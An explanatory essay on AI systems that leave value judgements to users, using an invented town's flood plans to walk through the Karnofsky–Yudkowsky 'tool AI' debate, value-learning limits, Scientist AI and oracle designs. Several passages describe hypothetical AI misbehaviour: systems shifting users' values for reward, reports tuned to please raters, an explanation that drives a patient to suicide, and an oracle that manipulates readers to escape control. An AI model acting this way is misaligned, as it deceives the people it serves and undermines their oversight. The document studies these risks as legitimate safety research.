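# AI systems that leave value judgements to their users

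## What it means to leave value judgements to the user

Some AI systems forecast what different courses of action would lead to, search for options and explain how they work, but leave value judgements to a person. A value judgement is a judgement that one outcome is better than another, or that a risk is worth taking. For example, a system might forecast how many homes a sea wall would keep dry in a given storm, and people who disagree about everything else can check that forecast when the storm comes. A person then decides whether keeping those homes dry is worth losing the salt marsh under the wall, and two people who agree on every fact about storms and marshes can still want different things built.

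Designers have a practical reason to leave value judgements to the user. A machine that acts on people's behalf needs some standard for what counts as a good result, and it has proved very hard to write human values down in full or to get a machine to learn them. If the user does the judging, designers can leave part of that problem unsolved. The user then has to know what they want, decide what they would give up for it, read forecasts carefully and judge options they may never have considered.

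### Karnofsky's tool

The term "tool AI" dates from a 2012 post on the discussion site LessWrong, which credits Holden Karnofsky with coining it. The post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why the charity evaluator GiveWell would not recommend the Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. As Karnofsky understood the Institute, it expected a future AI to reshape the world to maximise a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome. The result would then depend entirely on whether that function captured human values. Karnofsky objected that an AI could be extremely useful without acting on the world at all.

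A system that leaves value judgements to its user is defined by two steps. First, it calculates which action would maximise some parameter P, working from a fixed set of data. Then it summarises the calculation for a person, including what the action is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions also score high on P. An agent runs the same first step, but its second step is "Execute Action A". The two programs can therefore share nearly all their code. Programmers can replace the executing step with a reporting one wherever they can separate the calculation from the execution, and Karnofsky thought they could do this with most or all of the software of the time.

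Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which he says considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the one that scores best. A driver who dislikes the route can change some settings and look at another. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), a published exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Institute, already includes the point that "Google Maps doesn't drive your car".

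Karnofsky meant this as an argument about safety, since a program with no aim of its own has no reason to trick anyone. Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that a program that explains plans to people needs much the same careful design as one that carries them out. Karnofsky had also guessed that the distinction might explain why so few AI experts seemed worried, but in a 2016 post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy he reported that he no longer believed the experts had a strong reason of that sort. The definition is useful whether or not one accepts the safety argument.

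### Agents, oracles, predictors and value learning

An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. The same software can often run either as an agent or as a tool that only displays options. IBM's Watson ran as an agent when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and spoke its answers. Karnofsky pointed out that it could as easily display its top candidate answers instead, with a score for each.

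An oracle is an AI system confined to answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Karnofsky wanted to distinguish tools from oracles because the oracles in the discussions he had seen were mostly agents in a box, meaning systems with a goal of their own that people hoped to restrict to a single channel. A simpler difference is that an oracle's answers can include value judgements, as when a user asks it, "Which plan should we choose?"

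A predictor only assigns probabilities to statements about the world, such as "the river will top the quay this winter". The exchange between Karnofsky and Tallinn includes a two-line sketch of something close to a predictor, which takes in data and a hypothetical action and prints a prediction. The program never compares actions, so a person who wants a comparison has to run it several times and compare the results themselves. Tallinn replied that someone could wrap a trivial "master" program around it, which would repeatedly query the predictor for the commands that best served a measurable goal and send them out. Together, the two programs would be an agent. Karnofsky conceded that this was probably right. To tell whether a system only predicts, people therefore have to check what it has been connected to as well as its code.

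Value learning means getting an AI system to infer what people value, from their behaviour or their statements, so that it can act on it. A longer program in the same exchange does most of this. It builds a scoring function from what the user has typed, predicts and scores the outcome of every possible action, and reports the action with the highest score. Karnofsky described the first step as "just a human-quality function for understanding what the speaker wants". But to turn a few typed words into a complete scoring function, the program has to fill in everything the user did not mention. That is the main inference value learning requires, and the program has to make it even though it never acts.

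### Not acting and not ranking

Under Karnofsky's definition, a tool still ranks actions to find the one that maximises P, but it doesn't carry any of them out. Someone or something has to supply P. If the user supplies it in full, the value judgement is the user's, but if a programmer chooses it or the system guesses it, the user receives a ranking that rests on someone else's judgement or on nobody's.

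Deciding what is best and doing it are separate functions, though they are easy to confuse because the familiar picture of a dangerous AI combines them. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the functions a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Designers can automate each class to a different extent, so a machine may select an action that a person implements, or the reverse.

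Google Maps ranks routes without acting on the ranking. According to Google's help page on eco-friendly routes, when the feature is on, the app recommends the most fuel-efficient route if it arrives at roughly the same time as the fastest one. If the efficient route takes much longer or saves too little, the app shows the relative savings and lets the driver compare. Somebody had to decide what "roughly the same" means, which required a small judgement about how many minutes a litre of petrol is worth. The driver can turn the preference off, but the app still ranks the routes by recommending the fastest one.

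The Maeslant Barrier near Hook of Holland is an example of a system that acts without ranking outcomes. Its two gates, each 210 metres wide, can shut the waterway to the port of Rotterdam. According to *Maeslant Barrier*, a page by Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs it, the barrier closes without human intervention when the water is forecast to rise more than 3 metres above the national reference level near Rotterdam, or more than 2.9 metres near Dordrecht. A team watches and can step in. The computer only forecasts a water level and compares it with a fixed number. Any weighing of flooding against shipping delays was done beforehand by the people who set that number, and they can revise it. Dutch Water Sector, a news site, reported that Rijkswaterstaat lowered the trigger to 2.6 metres for storm Eleanor. The controller is far simpler than advanced AI, but a much more capable forecaster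 could be used in the same arrangement.

Products also move from one category to another. In August 2026, *Now you can chat with Google Maps to order food, reserve hotels* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported new uses for Ask Maps, the app's AI chat feature. In November, *Google Maps expands Ask Maps with itineraries, list search, and appointment booking* (Steele, 2026) reported more. Google's own announcement, *New Ask Maps features to help with holiday travel and prep* (Khorasani, 2026), uses the milder phrase "find local appointments". The difference between finding and booking matters because a program leaves the act to the person if it finds a free slot and waits for a tap, but not if it picks the slot and books it. Google Maps, the standard example of a tool, may now contain some agents, so it makes more sense to classify an app's functions one at a time than to classify the whole app.

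A tool-style system, in the strict sense, reports predictions or options and leaves a person to rank the outcomes and to act. It may still sort plans by cost if a user asks, because that only takes arithmetic. Treating the cheapest plan as the best one would be a value judgement, which remains with the user.

Even when a system meets this standard, the user still depends on it. Armstrong, in *Tools versus agents*, observed that a powerful system's plan for some large goal would probably not come with a clear label such as "cure all diseases". It would be a series of steps, such as funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician, and anyone judging the plan would depend on the system's own summary of where those steps lead.

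### Four flood plans

The discussion from here on uses an invented example. A low-lying coastal town has asked a tool-style system to work out the consequences of four flood plans. The town compares the plans on three criteria, or respects in which options can differ. Costs are in millions (m) and wetland is in hectares (ha).

| Plan | Cost | Homes protected | Wetland lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, sea wall | 80m | 900 | 40 ha |
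| B, restored marsh | 50m | 600 | 0 ha |
| C, relocation | 120m | 1,000 | 0 ha |
| D, small wall | 60m | 550 | 25 ha |

Part of the choice needs only the obvious value judgement that the town would rather spend less, protect more homes and lose less wetland. The marsh (B) costs 50m, protects 600 homes and destroys no wetland, while the small wall (D) costs 60m, protects 550 homes and destroys 25 hectares. B is better on all three, so anyone who cares only about these things has no reason to pick D. The system can set D aside and explain why without taking sides in any of the town's real disagreements.

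It cannot do the same with A, B or C. Each is an undominated option, meaning that no other option equals or beats it on every criterion while beating it on at least one. Moving from B to A protects 300 more homes, but costs another 30m and loses 40 hectares of wetland. Moving from B to C protects 400 more homes for another 70m, with no wetland lost under either option. Between A and C, the extra 40m for relocation protects 100 more homes and spares the 40 hectares. Councils that accept every figure in the table could still choose differently. One with a small budget could defend B, one whose voters remember the last flood could defend C, and one that cannot find 120m but thinks 600 homes too few might settle on A.

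Suppose a councillor pastes the table into a chatbot, asks which plan is best, and gets back "B, the restored marsh". That may be a sensible choice, but the table does not determine it. The answer must rest on a further assumption, perhaps that cost per protected home is what matters. On that measure B comes first, at about 83,000 a home, against about 89,000 for A and 120,000 for C. If the chatbot stated the assumption, the councillor could accept or reject it. If it doesn't, its answer is a case of silent value completion, which means using an undeclared assumption to name a winner that the stated values do not determine.

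Even the verdict on D depends on the list of criteria being complete. Before the Dutch built the Maeslant Barrier, an independent committee also examined four options. According to Rijkswaterstaat, the factors it considered included cost, building time, the effect on the economy and how well the barrier would blend into the landscape. If the town added building time to its table, and the small wall would be ready two years before the marsh, the town could no longer rule D out.

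The town's own work, in the order in which it comes up, is this:

1. Decide how much the system may do: only forecast, or also propose plans, discard some of them, or recommend one.
2. List what matters before asking the system for plans. If building time counts, it has to be on the list.
3. State the trade-offs, such as how much money or wetland the town would give up to protect another hundred homes. The system can help through elicitation, which means drawing out a person's aims and trade-offs by asking questions. The answers may take the form of weights, numbers saying how much a move from worst to best on one criterion counts against the same move on the others.
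4. Read the forecasts and look for value judgements buried in them. "Protected" has to mean protected against some particular storm, and someone chose the storm.
5. Look through the undominated plans, including the unfamiliar ones, without letting the order or wording of the list make the choice.
6. Decide, and answer for the decision. Where there are more judgements than people can make one by one, or the townspeople disagree, they also have to settle who judges what.

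## Which value-learning problems this avoids and which remain

The town has to do all this work because the designers declined to do it. Whether that arrangement is worthwhile depends on which problems it lets the designers avoid. An agent that learns people's values faces at least four separate difficulties, and handing the judgement to a person affects each one differently. Some of them return once the system has to search for plans and explain them.

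### Behaviour does not fix values

One way to teach a machine what someone values is to let it watch them. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for the reward function (a rule that scores what happens) behind the person's behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high score.

People make mistakes, though, so the machine has to work out which actions show what a person wants and which are errors. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which a child points at a tray of five treats or a tray of two, and gets the other one. Three-year-olds often point at the five, even though they understand the rule. A machine that didn't recognise this as a mistake would infer that they prefer two treats to five.

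In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that no amount of observing a person's behaviour is enough to determine what the person values. They describe a person using a policy π, which is what the person does in every situation, and a reward function R, which is what the person values. A planner p, which contains all the person's biases and mistakes, turns values into actions, so that p(R) = π. The machine has to infer p and R from π. To make this as easy as possible, they assume that the machine already has a perfect description of π and can predict everything the person will do.

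The first theorem in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π when given R. One such planner ignores R and always produces π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any values.

Suppose a councillor in the flood-prone town always votes to keep the marsh. Several explanations fit the votes equally well:

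| What the councillor values | How the councillor reasons | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Having the marsh | Picks the best option by those values | Keep |
| Being rid of the marsh | Picks the worst option by those values | Keep |
| Nothing at all | Votes the same way whatever the values | Keep |
| Casting exactly these votes | Takes whatever scores highest right now | Keep |

Anyone who knows people would choose the top row, but it is hard to state a rule that selects it. Occam's razor, the natural candidate, favours the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann found that it doesn't help when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Reversing both the values and the reasoning takes two minus signs, so the explanation that a person loves marshes and reasons well is almost as simple as the explanation that they hate marshes and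 reason backwards. A programmer can build the bottom two rows straight from the voting record, which makes them about as simple as any explanation can be.

The sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it must include the details of human error, such as why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it. Even if it is wrong, the reversal is a serious problem, because a machine that got the sign wrong would drain the marsh.

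An assumption about how people reason would narrow down the possible explanations of their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because observation cannot supply them, so somebody has to put them in. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes assuming that people reason about as well as their limited time and brainpower allow, which may be enough to exclude the strange explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a related idea and thought it extremely difficult to carry out.

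Much milder biases than reasoning backwards cause the same problem. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates, and an observer who sees only the choices. If the user overlooks half of all successes, they treat an option that works 80% of the time just as an unbiased person would treat one that works 40% of the time. The observer can only guess whether the user is biased and the true rate is 80%, or the user is unbiased and the true rate is 40%.

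Active testing sometimes helps. If confirmation bias leads a user to discount the failures of an option they believe in, the observer can make that option fail many times in a row and see whether the user gives up on it. The test reveals nothing about a user who overlooks successes, because that user sees a run of failures just as an unbiased user would. Few people would want a planning system that makes their choices fail to study them.

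A tool-style system can ask its users what they want. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that it is much easier to tell a machine you would like coffee at 8am every day than to make it yourself for several days while the machine watches. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves its own version of the limit on passive records and adds that direct, reliable statements of preference can get around it. If the councillors rank the plans themselves, the problem doesn't arise, because the system can do its job without knowing what they value.

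The problem returns in a weaker form when the system acts on what the user has typed. Typing is behaviour too, so the theorem covers it. A system that reads "keep the marsh" as a wish to keep the marsh is assuming that people mostly mean what they say. That is a much safer assumption than a theory of human error, and a user can spot a misreading and correct it. The problem returns in full if the system infers the user's priorities from past clicks.

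Human error also remains. A councillor whose bias distorts their votes will probably rank the plans with the same bias, and the system does not try to work out what they would have chosen without it.

### A value function has to cover every outcome

An agent may bring about situations that nobody foresaw, so its value function has to score all of them sensibly. Thirty yes-or-no features can describe more than a billion outcomes. A short formula can give every outcome a score, but the scores also have to be sensible for combinations of features that nobody has considered.

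Sotala gives an example from American law, which traditionally held that a landowner also controlled everything above the land "to an indefinite extent, upwards". After the aeroplane was invented, Congress declared the airways public. The Supreme Court upheld this in 1946, partly because any flight across the country would otherwise have exposed its operator to countless trespass suits. A machine that had learned the old rule as a preference, without the reasons behind it, could not have worked out that landowners would lose little while travellers gained a great deal.

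People can wait to make a value judgement until the question comes up. Nobody needed a view on air traffic before there were aircraft. Similarly, the town only has to rank its three undominated plans, not every possible coastline, and that takes at most three pairwise comparisons. Waiting greatly reduces the number of judgements people have to make, and it may save more work than any other part of the arrangement.

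Something still has to pick those few plans, and the columns that describe them, from all the possible ones. The user also has to judge unfamiliar cases, perhaps at short notice. American lawmakers had years to get used to aeroplanes before the courts settled who owned the airspace, but a council that has never moved a neighbourhood may have one meeting to decide what it thinks of relocation.

### Hard optimisation finds the errors in a goal

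Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, distinguish two ways an agent can end up with a bad goal. One is goal misspecification, in which the objective developers train the system on fails to capture what they meant. King Midas, for example, wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food and his daughter did too. An AI told to make deadly diseases less common could in principle do so by eliminating all life. Bengio and colleagues think a foolproof objective might have to list an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours, which nobody can do.

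In goal misgeneralisation, the objective is right but the system learns a different one that happened to match it during training. In one experiment, an agent earned a reward in a video game if and only if it collected a coin, which was usually at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end anyway.

Both problems get worse as an AI becomes more capable. Bengio and colleagues explain this with two objectives, A and B, where A is what people want and B is a measurable stand-in for it. Raising B improves A at first because the two are correlated, but past some point the correlation breaks down and A gets worse as B keeps rising. They illustrate this with a story, probably invented, about a factory that had a quota for the number of nails and made many tiny, useless ones. When the quota changed to weight, the factory made huge, useless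 ones.

A tool-style system shows its user a forecast of what a plan would do before anyone carries it out. Midas would see that his wish will turn his daughter to gold, and he would change it. If the system has a bad objective, the user can reject its proposal, whereas an agent might have acted on that objective and caused a disaster. This is a large gain, but it only covers faults that the user can see in the forecast.

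If the town asks for the lowest cost per protected home and the system searches thousands of layouts, its first choice may well be to put a wall around the densest block of flats and leave the care home outside. A map would show that at once, but an error in the forecast is much harder to see. If 10,000 designs would each protect 600 homes, and the model's forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of 50 homes, the design at the top of the list will have a forecast of about 790 homes, because the search picks the largest overestimate. With only four designs, the top forecast would be about 650.

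The more extensively a system searches, the less a user should trust the figure it predicts for the top design. The town can guard against this by checking the top few designs with a separate model that doesn't share the first one's errors.

Misgeneralisation can also affect a system that only writes reports. If developers train it on people's ratings, it may learn to write reports that people like, which will differ from accurate ones when the truth is unwelcome or hard to check. Bengio and colleagues propose a design called Scientist AI, which is trained to explain observations rather than to please people.

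### Values change and a fixed objective does not

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that many alignment methods treat one set of values as a permanent target. But people's judgements can change even over two weeks. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked participants to choose between kidney patients, and over that period participants changed their answer to a repeated case 6 to 20% of the time.

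An agent can also change people's values itself. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a model in which a person's reward function depends on their state of mind, which the AI's actions can alter. In one example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially hates them and scores the first exposure at −100. That exposure makes him a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. After five exposures the total is −100 + 400 = 300. A system that maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

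Relying only on Bob's original values doesn't solve this either. If he already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his values, it will keep showing them to him indefinitely. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot with the same fault. It encourages unhealthy thinking that its patient endorsed at the start but might later have questioned. They compared eight definitions of alignment for people whose values change, and each one either risked influencing people in ways they wouldn't want or was so cautious that the system would often do nothing.

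When a person makes the judgement, they use the values they hold at the time. The town can elect a new council and choose differently next time without retraining the system. This avoids the problem of an objective that stays fixed while people's values change, unless someone has saved the old council's weightings and still uses them. It doesn't settle whose values should count over time, since a sea wall may stand for decades and the people who later live behind it will have had no vote on it.

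The problem of influence also remains. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if success means satisfying the preferences people express, nobody can distinguish a system that respects those preferences from one that shapes them. This applies to a system's reports as much as to its actions. If developers tune a planning system to maximise councillors' satisfaction with its advice, it has the same incentive as the system that converted Bob.

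### Karnofsky's program, line by line

The four problems so far concern the values themselves. A planning system has to do other things as well, and the longer of Karnofsky's two programs is short enough to go through in full:

1. Build a utility function from what the user typed.
2. Take each possible action in turn.
3. Predict the action's outcome from a fixed body of data.
4. Score the outcome, and keep the action if it beats the best so far.
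5. Report the winning action, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and conditions.

Karnofsky told Tallinn that only the prediction in step 3 needed to go beyond what people and computers could already do. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky called four parts "magical", meaning that nobody had yet said how they worked: understanding the request, modelling the world, searching for plans and explaining the result.

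Understanding the request (step 1) requires the most knowledge of human values because it is the value-learning step. If a user only asks for a ranking by cost, the program can understand the request without value learning.

Modelling the world (step 3) mostly needs facts. Some of those facts are about values, since nobody can forecast how many households will refuse to relocate without knowing what they are attached to. But a forecaster can know that people love their street without judging whether they should stay, and the forecast can be checked against what happens. When Karnofsky asked Tallinn which function worried him, Tallinn named this one. He feared that a powerful system might do harm while working out an answer, for example by seizing vast resources for the calculation. Karnofsky saw the prediction as a calculation on fixed data, and noted that people routinely estimate what an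 action would do without doing it. They never settled the dispute, which matters for safety but has little to do with whose values the system uses.

The search (steps 2 and 4) cannot work as written, because no computer can check every possible action. Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps doesn't check every route. His other example was the Rubik's Cube, where everyone agrees on what counts as solved and anyone can count the moves. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A planner working on a harder problem will at best find a good answer, and which one it finds will depend partly on which options its algorithm can easily generate.

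The cube shows that a search can be very hard without involving human values. But a search for flood plans needs some score to guide it, and the user never sees the plans the search fails to reach. If the program is much better at designing walls than marshes, the town will get a list of plans for walls.

The report (step 5) caused the longest argument. Yudkowsky's example was Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which might advise moving a pawn when the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A system might likewise propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and people would be unable to check that the protein would fold as predicted. If the designers require plans that users can understand, the program has to predict how users will react to different explanations and choose among them on that basis.

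Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks a system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells the patient that death is near and certain, and the patient despairs and commits suicide. This plan gets a perfect score because it eliminates the disease and the treatment costs nothing.

This failure requires a program that chooses its words for their effects, and Karnofsky replied in the comments that he had no such program in mind. In his version, one fixed routine would print the plan and another would answer questions of the form "What will be its effect on ___?" Neither would choose its output to serve a goal. A person would read the results, adjust the program until its plan looked safe and desirable, and carry out the plan by other means.

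Yudkowsky's reply to this is harder to answer. Every action has a huge number of effects, and someone who asks about them means the ones they care about. He imagined a plan that frees up a lot of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music collections. A system that doesn't know people value music might not mention this when it describes the plan. If it lists every file change to be safe, it will include changes to its own internal files, and the list will be too long for anyone to read. A usable summary has to leave out almost everything, and what it should leave out depends on what people care about.

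### How much of the reply survives

Yudkowsky is right that a planner which writes summaries needs some information about human values, but it needs much less than an agent does. To mention the music, the planner needs only the information that people care about music. An agent choosing between a music collection and a person's safety would need a measure of how much people care about each. A rough list of things that matter to people is far easier to write than a full set of trade-offs, and a list that is too long only takes longer to read. An omission is more serious, because the user may not know to ask about what is missing. Armstrong's worry about relying on a system's summary of a long plan is serious for the same reason.

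The reply is much weaker against a predictor. A predictor has to understand the statement it is given, but it doesn't have to interpret anyone's wishes or search for plans, and it reports only a single number. Of Yudkowsky's four parts, only the world model remains nearly as difficult as before, and that is the part that depends mainly on facts.

Users have to invent the plans and think of the questions themselves. If nobody asks how the sea wall will affect the eel fishery, the predictor's output won't cover it. A town that finds this too laborious can add a planning program that uses the predictor, much like Tallinn's "master" program. But that program will need a score to choose between plans, which brings back most of the problems on Yudkowsky's list.

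Some of Karnofsky's defenders thought Yudkowsky had misunderstood the proposal. They took it to mean decision-support software that plans a route, or suggests a treatment using a score the user provides, in a domain small enough for people to test the model thoroughly before trusting it. Karnofsky's text, reposted on LessWrong as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, partly supports them. It describes a tool that shows its scores, and Karnofsky accepts that the tool may misread a question and rank the wrong option first.

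In the comments, Karnofsky added that nobody could make sense of a dump of Google Maps' calculations, but the route on the map makes its prediction easy to follow. Yudkowsky doubted that this would carry over to more complicated software. The winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest in recommending films, blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be considerably harder to work out why it recommended a given film. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good ways of finding out, but neither he nor Yudkowsky had checked.

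The defence works well for cases like the flood plans, where engineers can test the water model against past storms and the council can see every column. It doesn't support everything Karnofsky claimed. He told Tallinn that the system he had in mind was not necessarily narrow, and he expected it to be capable of curing every disease. When a user asks a system like that for an open-ended plan, the problem of deciding which effects to mention remains.

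The table sets out what happens to each problem when a person makes the value judgements, and what that person then has to do.

| Problem | Effect of leaving the judgement to a person | New burden on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour does not fix values | Gone if the user ranks the options; returns if the system infers priorities from behaviour | Say what you want, and catch your own biases |
| A value function must cover every outcome | Much smaller, since only the options shown need comparing | Judge unfamiliar options, sometimes quickly |
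| Hard optimisation exploits a flawed goal | The system no longer acts on the flaw, but any search can still exploit it | Distrust the top forecast and have it checked separately |
| Values change | No frozen objective, but the system can still influence the user | Revisit old weights, and notice when advice is changing your aims |
| Understanding the request | Still hard for a planner; a predictor only has to understand a statement | Word requests and questions precisely |
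| Modelling the world | Unchanged | Compare forecasts with what happens |
| Searching for plans | Unchanged for a planner; a predictor does not search | Ask what the search missed, or invent the plans yourself |
| Explaining the result | The system needs to know what people care about, but not how much | Ask about effects the report leaves out |

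## Choosing how much the system may decide

The town's share of this work depends on the kind of system it uses, which can range from a program that only reports probabilities to one that carries out the work itself.

| Design | What the town might ask | What it would get back |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | If we restore the marsh, will the next big storm flood more than 200 homes? | A probability |
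| Oracle | What will the highest water level be next month? | One answer, from a system that gains nothing by manipulating its readers |
| Planner | What could we build for under 120m? | A list of plans, with forecasts for each |
| Agent | Get the marsh restored for 50m. | Permits, contracts and earthworks, with questions along the way |

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The most detailed proposal for a predictor is Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues proposed it in 2025 to speed up science, check the actions of AI agents, and help researchers build more capable AI safely. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives a formal argument for the predictor at the centre of Scientist AI. It sets out the conditions such a program would have to satisfy, and leaves building one to later work.

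The design starts with training data that record who wrote each claim and when. If a contractor writes that a culvert is clear, the data record that the contractor wrote this on a certain date, and leave open whether it is true. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements are recorded as facts. Value judgements are treated like other claims. "Red is the best color" becomes a record that a named person said so, which lets the program learn who holds which values without adopting any of them.

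The program then has to work out what the records imply. Its target is a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities reached by starting with a broad set of possible explanations and shifting weight towards those that best account for the data. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the culvert is blocked. The contractor would report it clear 90% of the time if it were clear, and 60% of the time if it were blocked, because checking is inconvenient. After the report, the chance of a blockage is 0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 14%, whereas a program that took the report as fact would put it at zero.

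No computer can do this exactly for everything people have written, so a neural network approximates it. A component called the Explainer helps by proposing unobserved statements that might account for the records. When a record contains a claim, one of the proposals must be that the claim is true. This pushes the network to estimate what is true as well as what people would write.

During training, the network's score depends only on how closely it matches the posterior for a fixed set of data. Events after release can affect training only as ordinary records in the data for a new run. Developers also may not choose between two trained versions based on whose forecasts did better in use.

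This rule is necessary because accuracy alone would not prevent steering. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves up or down one step at a time, where any published forecast between 25% and 75% becomes the actual probability. A program could drive the number to 10 by forecasting a 75% chance of a rise whenever it was below 10 and a 25% chance whenever it was above, and every forecast would be accurate. They call a predictor consequence-invariant if swapping equally likely futures leaves its answers unchanged. Such a predictor could not pull the number towards 10 from both sides, because it would have to treat −10 the same way. It could still pull the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

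The last part is a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates the probability p of a specified harm, both if it answers and if it stays silent. It withholds the answer if answering would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set amount.

Measuring harm this way already involves a value judgement. With a threshold of 0.69, roughly a doubling of the odds, the guardrail blocks an answer that would raise a risk from 1% to 2%. It also blocks one that would raise a risk from one in a million to two in a million, unless the designers have set a floor that ignores such small probabilities. But it lets through an answer that would raise a risk from 50% to 65%. Someone who cared about the expected number of victims would choose a different measure.

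### What the safety bound shows

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, its answers would together raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a second threshold, which covers the whole period of use. Their theorem puts a limit on the chance that training produces one:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

When randomly initialised predictors are grouped by training score, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

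The proof is short, so most of the argument is about why C and R should be small. R should be small because serious harm would require many errors that fit together. In one example, the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and harming users would require it to misjudge 100 turns with each of 100 people. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. The theorem does not assume independence, and the figure deserves little weight, because a network that underrated one kind of distress would make many of those errors at once. C should be small because training never rewards an answer for its consequences, so it should not directly favour dangerous predictors.

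Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Finding many dangerous predictors in tests could refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not confirm it. The argument also assumes that nobody has selected the training data to cause harm, and that a perfect predictor behind the guardrail would stay safe over a long period. The second assumption could easily fail, because the effects of answers that each pass the guardrail can add up. If 50 answers each raised the log-odds by 0.1, and the increases accumulated, a 1% risk would become a 60% risk. The bound does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or people who use accurate predictions to do harm.

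People have to define the harm and set both thresholds. Bengio and colleagues accept that a definition that could withstand hard optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. They think an imperfect one is enough here because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. But the guardrail determines which of the town's questions go unanswered. If the designers count public panic as a harm, a forecast that the sea wall will fail might never reach the people living behind it. The design also assumes that not answering is safe, which would be wrong on the night of a storm. The paper leaves such cases to separate analysis.

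As with any predictor, the town supplies the plans, the questions and the ranking. The designers' values affect the system through its definition of harm and its thresholds, whether or not the probabilities themselves can be free of values.

### Oracles with no reward for manipulation

Scientist AI is meant to prevent a wish to manipulate people from forming. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, instead assumed that an oracle maximises its reward, that it would get the highest reward by escaping human control, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead someone to release it. They looked for designs that would be safe even under these assumptions.

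A counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it can't earn one by using the answer to manipulate people. Suppose a town asks for next month's highest water level. In a random share of cases, say one in a hundred, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process waits a month, reads the gauge and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In the other cases, the town switches the oracle off without a reward and only then reads the answer.

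The scoring rule has to give an honest estimate the best expected score. A penalty equal to the squared error does this. If the true value is equally likely to be 3 or 4 metres, an answer of 3.5 has an expected penalty of 0.25, while an answer of 3 has one of 0.5.

The oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its prediction, because publishing a forecast can change the result. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies whose results changed when a forecast was published. A company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 if the network publicly forecast 6. The network's error fell to zero for forecasts nobody saw, but not for published ones. Publishing a forecast would not change water levels, but it would change the number of injuries, because a warning would lead some people to leave.

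The design is poorly suited to comparing the flood plans, because an automatic process must be able to check the answer when nobody reads it. Asking whether a medical treatment works, for example, is useful only if people test the treatment when the answer stays hidden. To ask how many homes the marsh would protect, the town would have to promise to build the marsh whenever the answer stayed hidden, and then wait for a storm to test the answer.

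People can read every answer from a low-bandwidth oracle, but it can only choose from a list of answers they have already judged safe. An oracle that can only reply "A", "B" or "C" has little scope to manipulate anyone. Its reward must also depend only on the current answer, because otherwise it could give a series of answers that were harmless individually but dangerous together. The same danger arises if people split a question. If they trust messages of up to 5 bits, they can allow 32 possible answers. They could get a 10-bit answer, which allows 1,024 possibilities, by asking two oracles for half each. But the two halves might be dangerous in combination unless people can check and reward the first before asking for the second.

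This oracle works best when hearing the answer does not change which answer is right. It is poorly suited to predicting which share price will rise most, because naming a company could lead investors to buy its shares. It can also take questions that have no measurable answer. A funder could ask which research project on a list is most promising, fund that project and a random one, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow the funder's assessment to be entirely subjective. The oracle would then choose a project by predicting the funder's value judgement. Restricting the oracle's output limits manipulation, but the oracle can still rank the projects.

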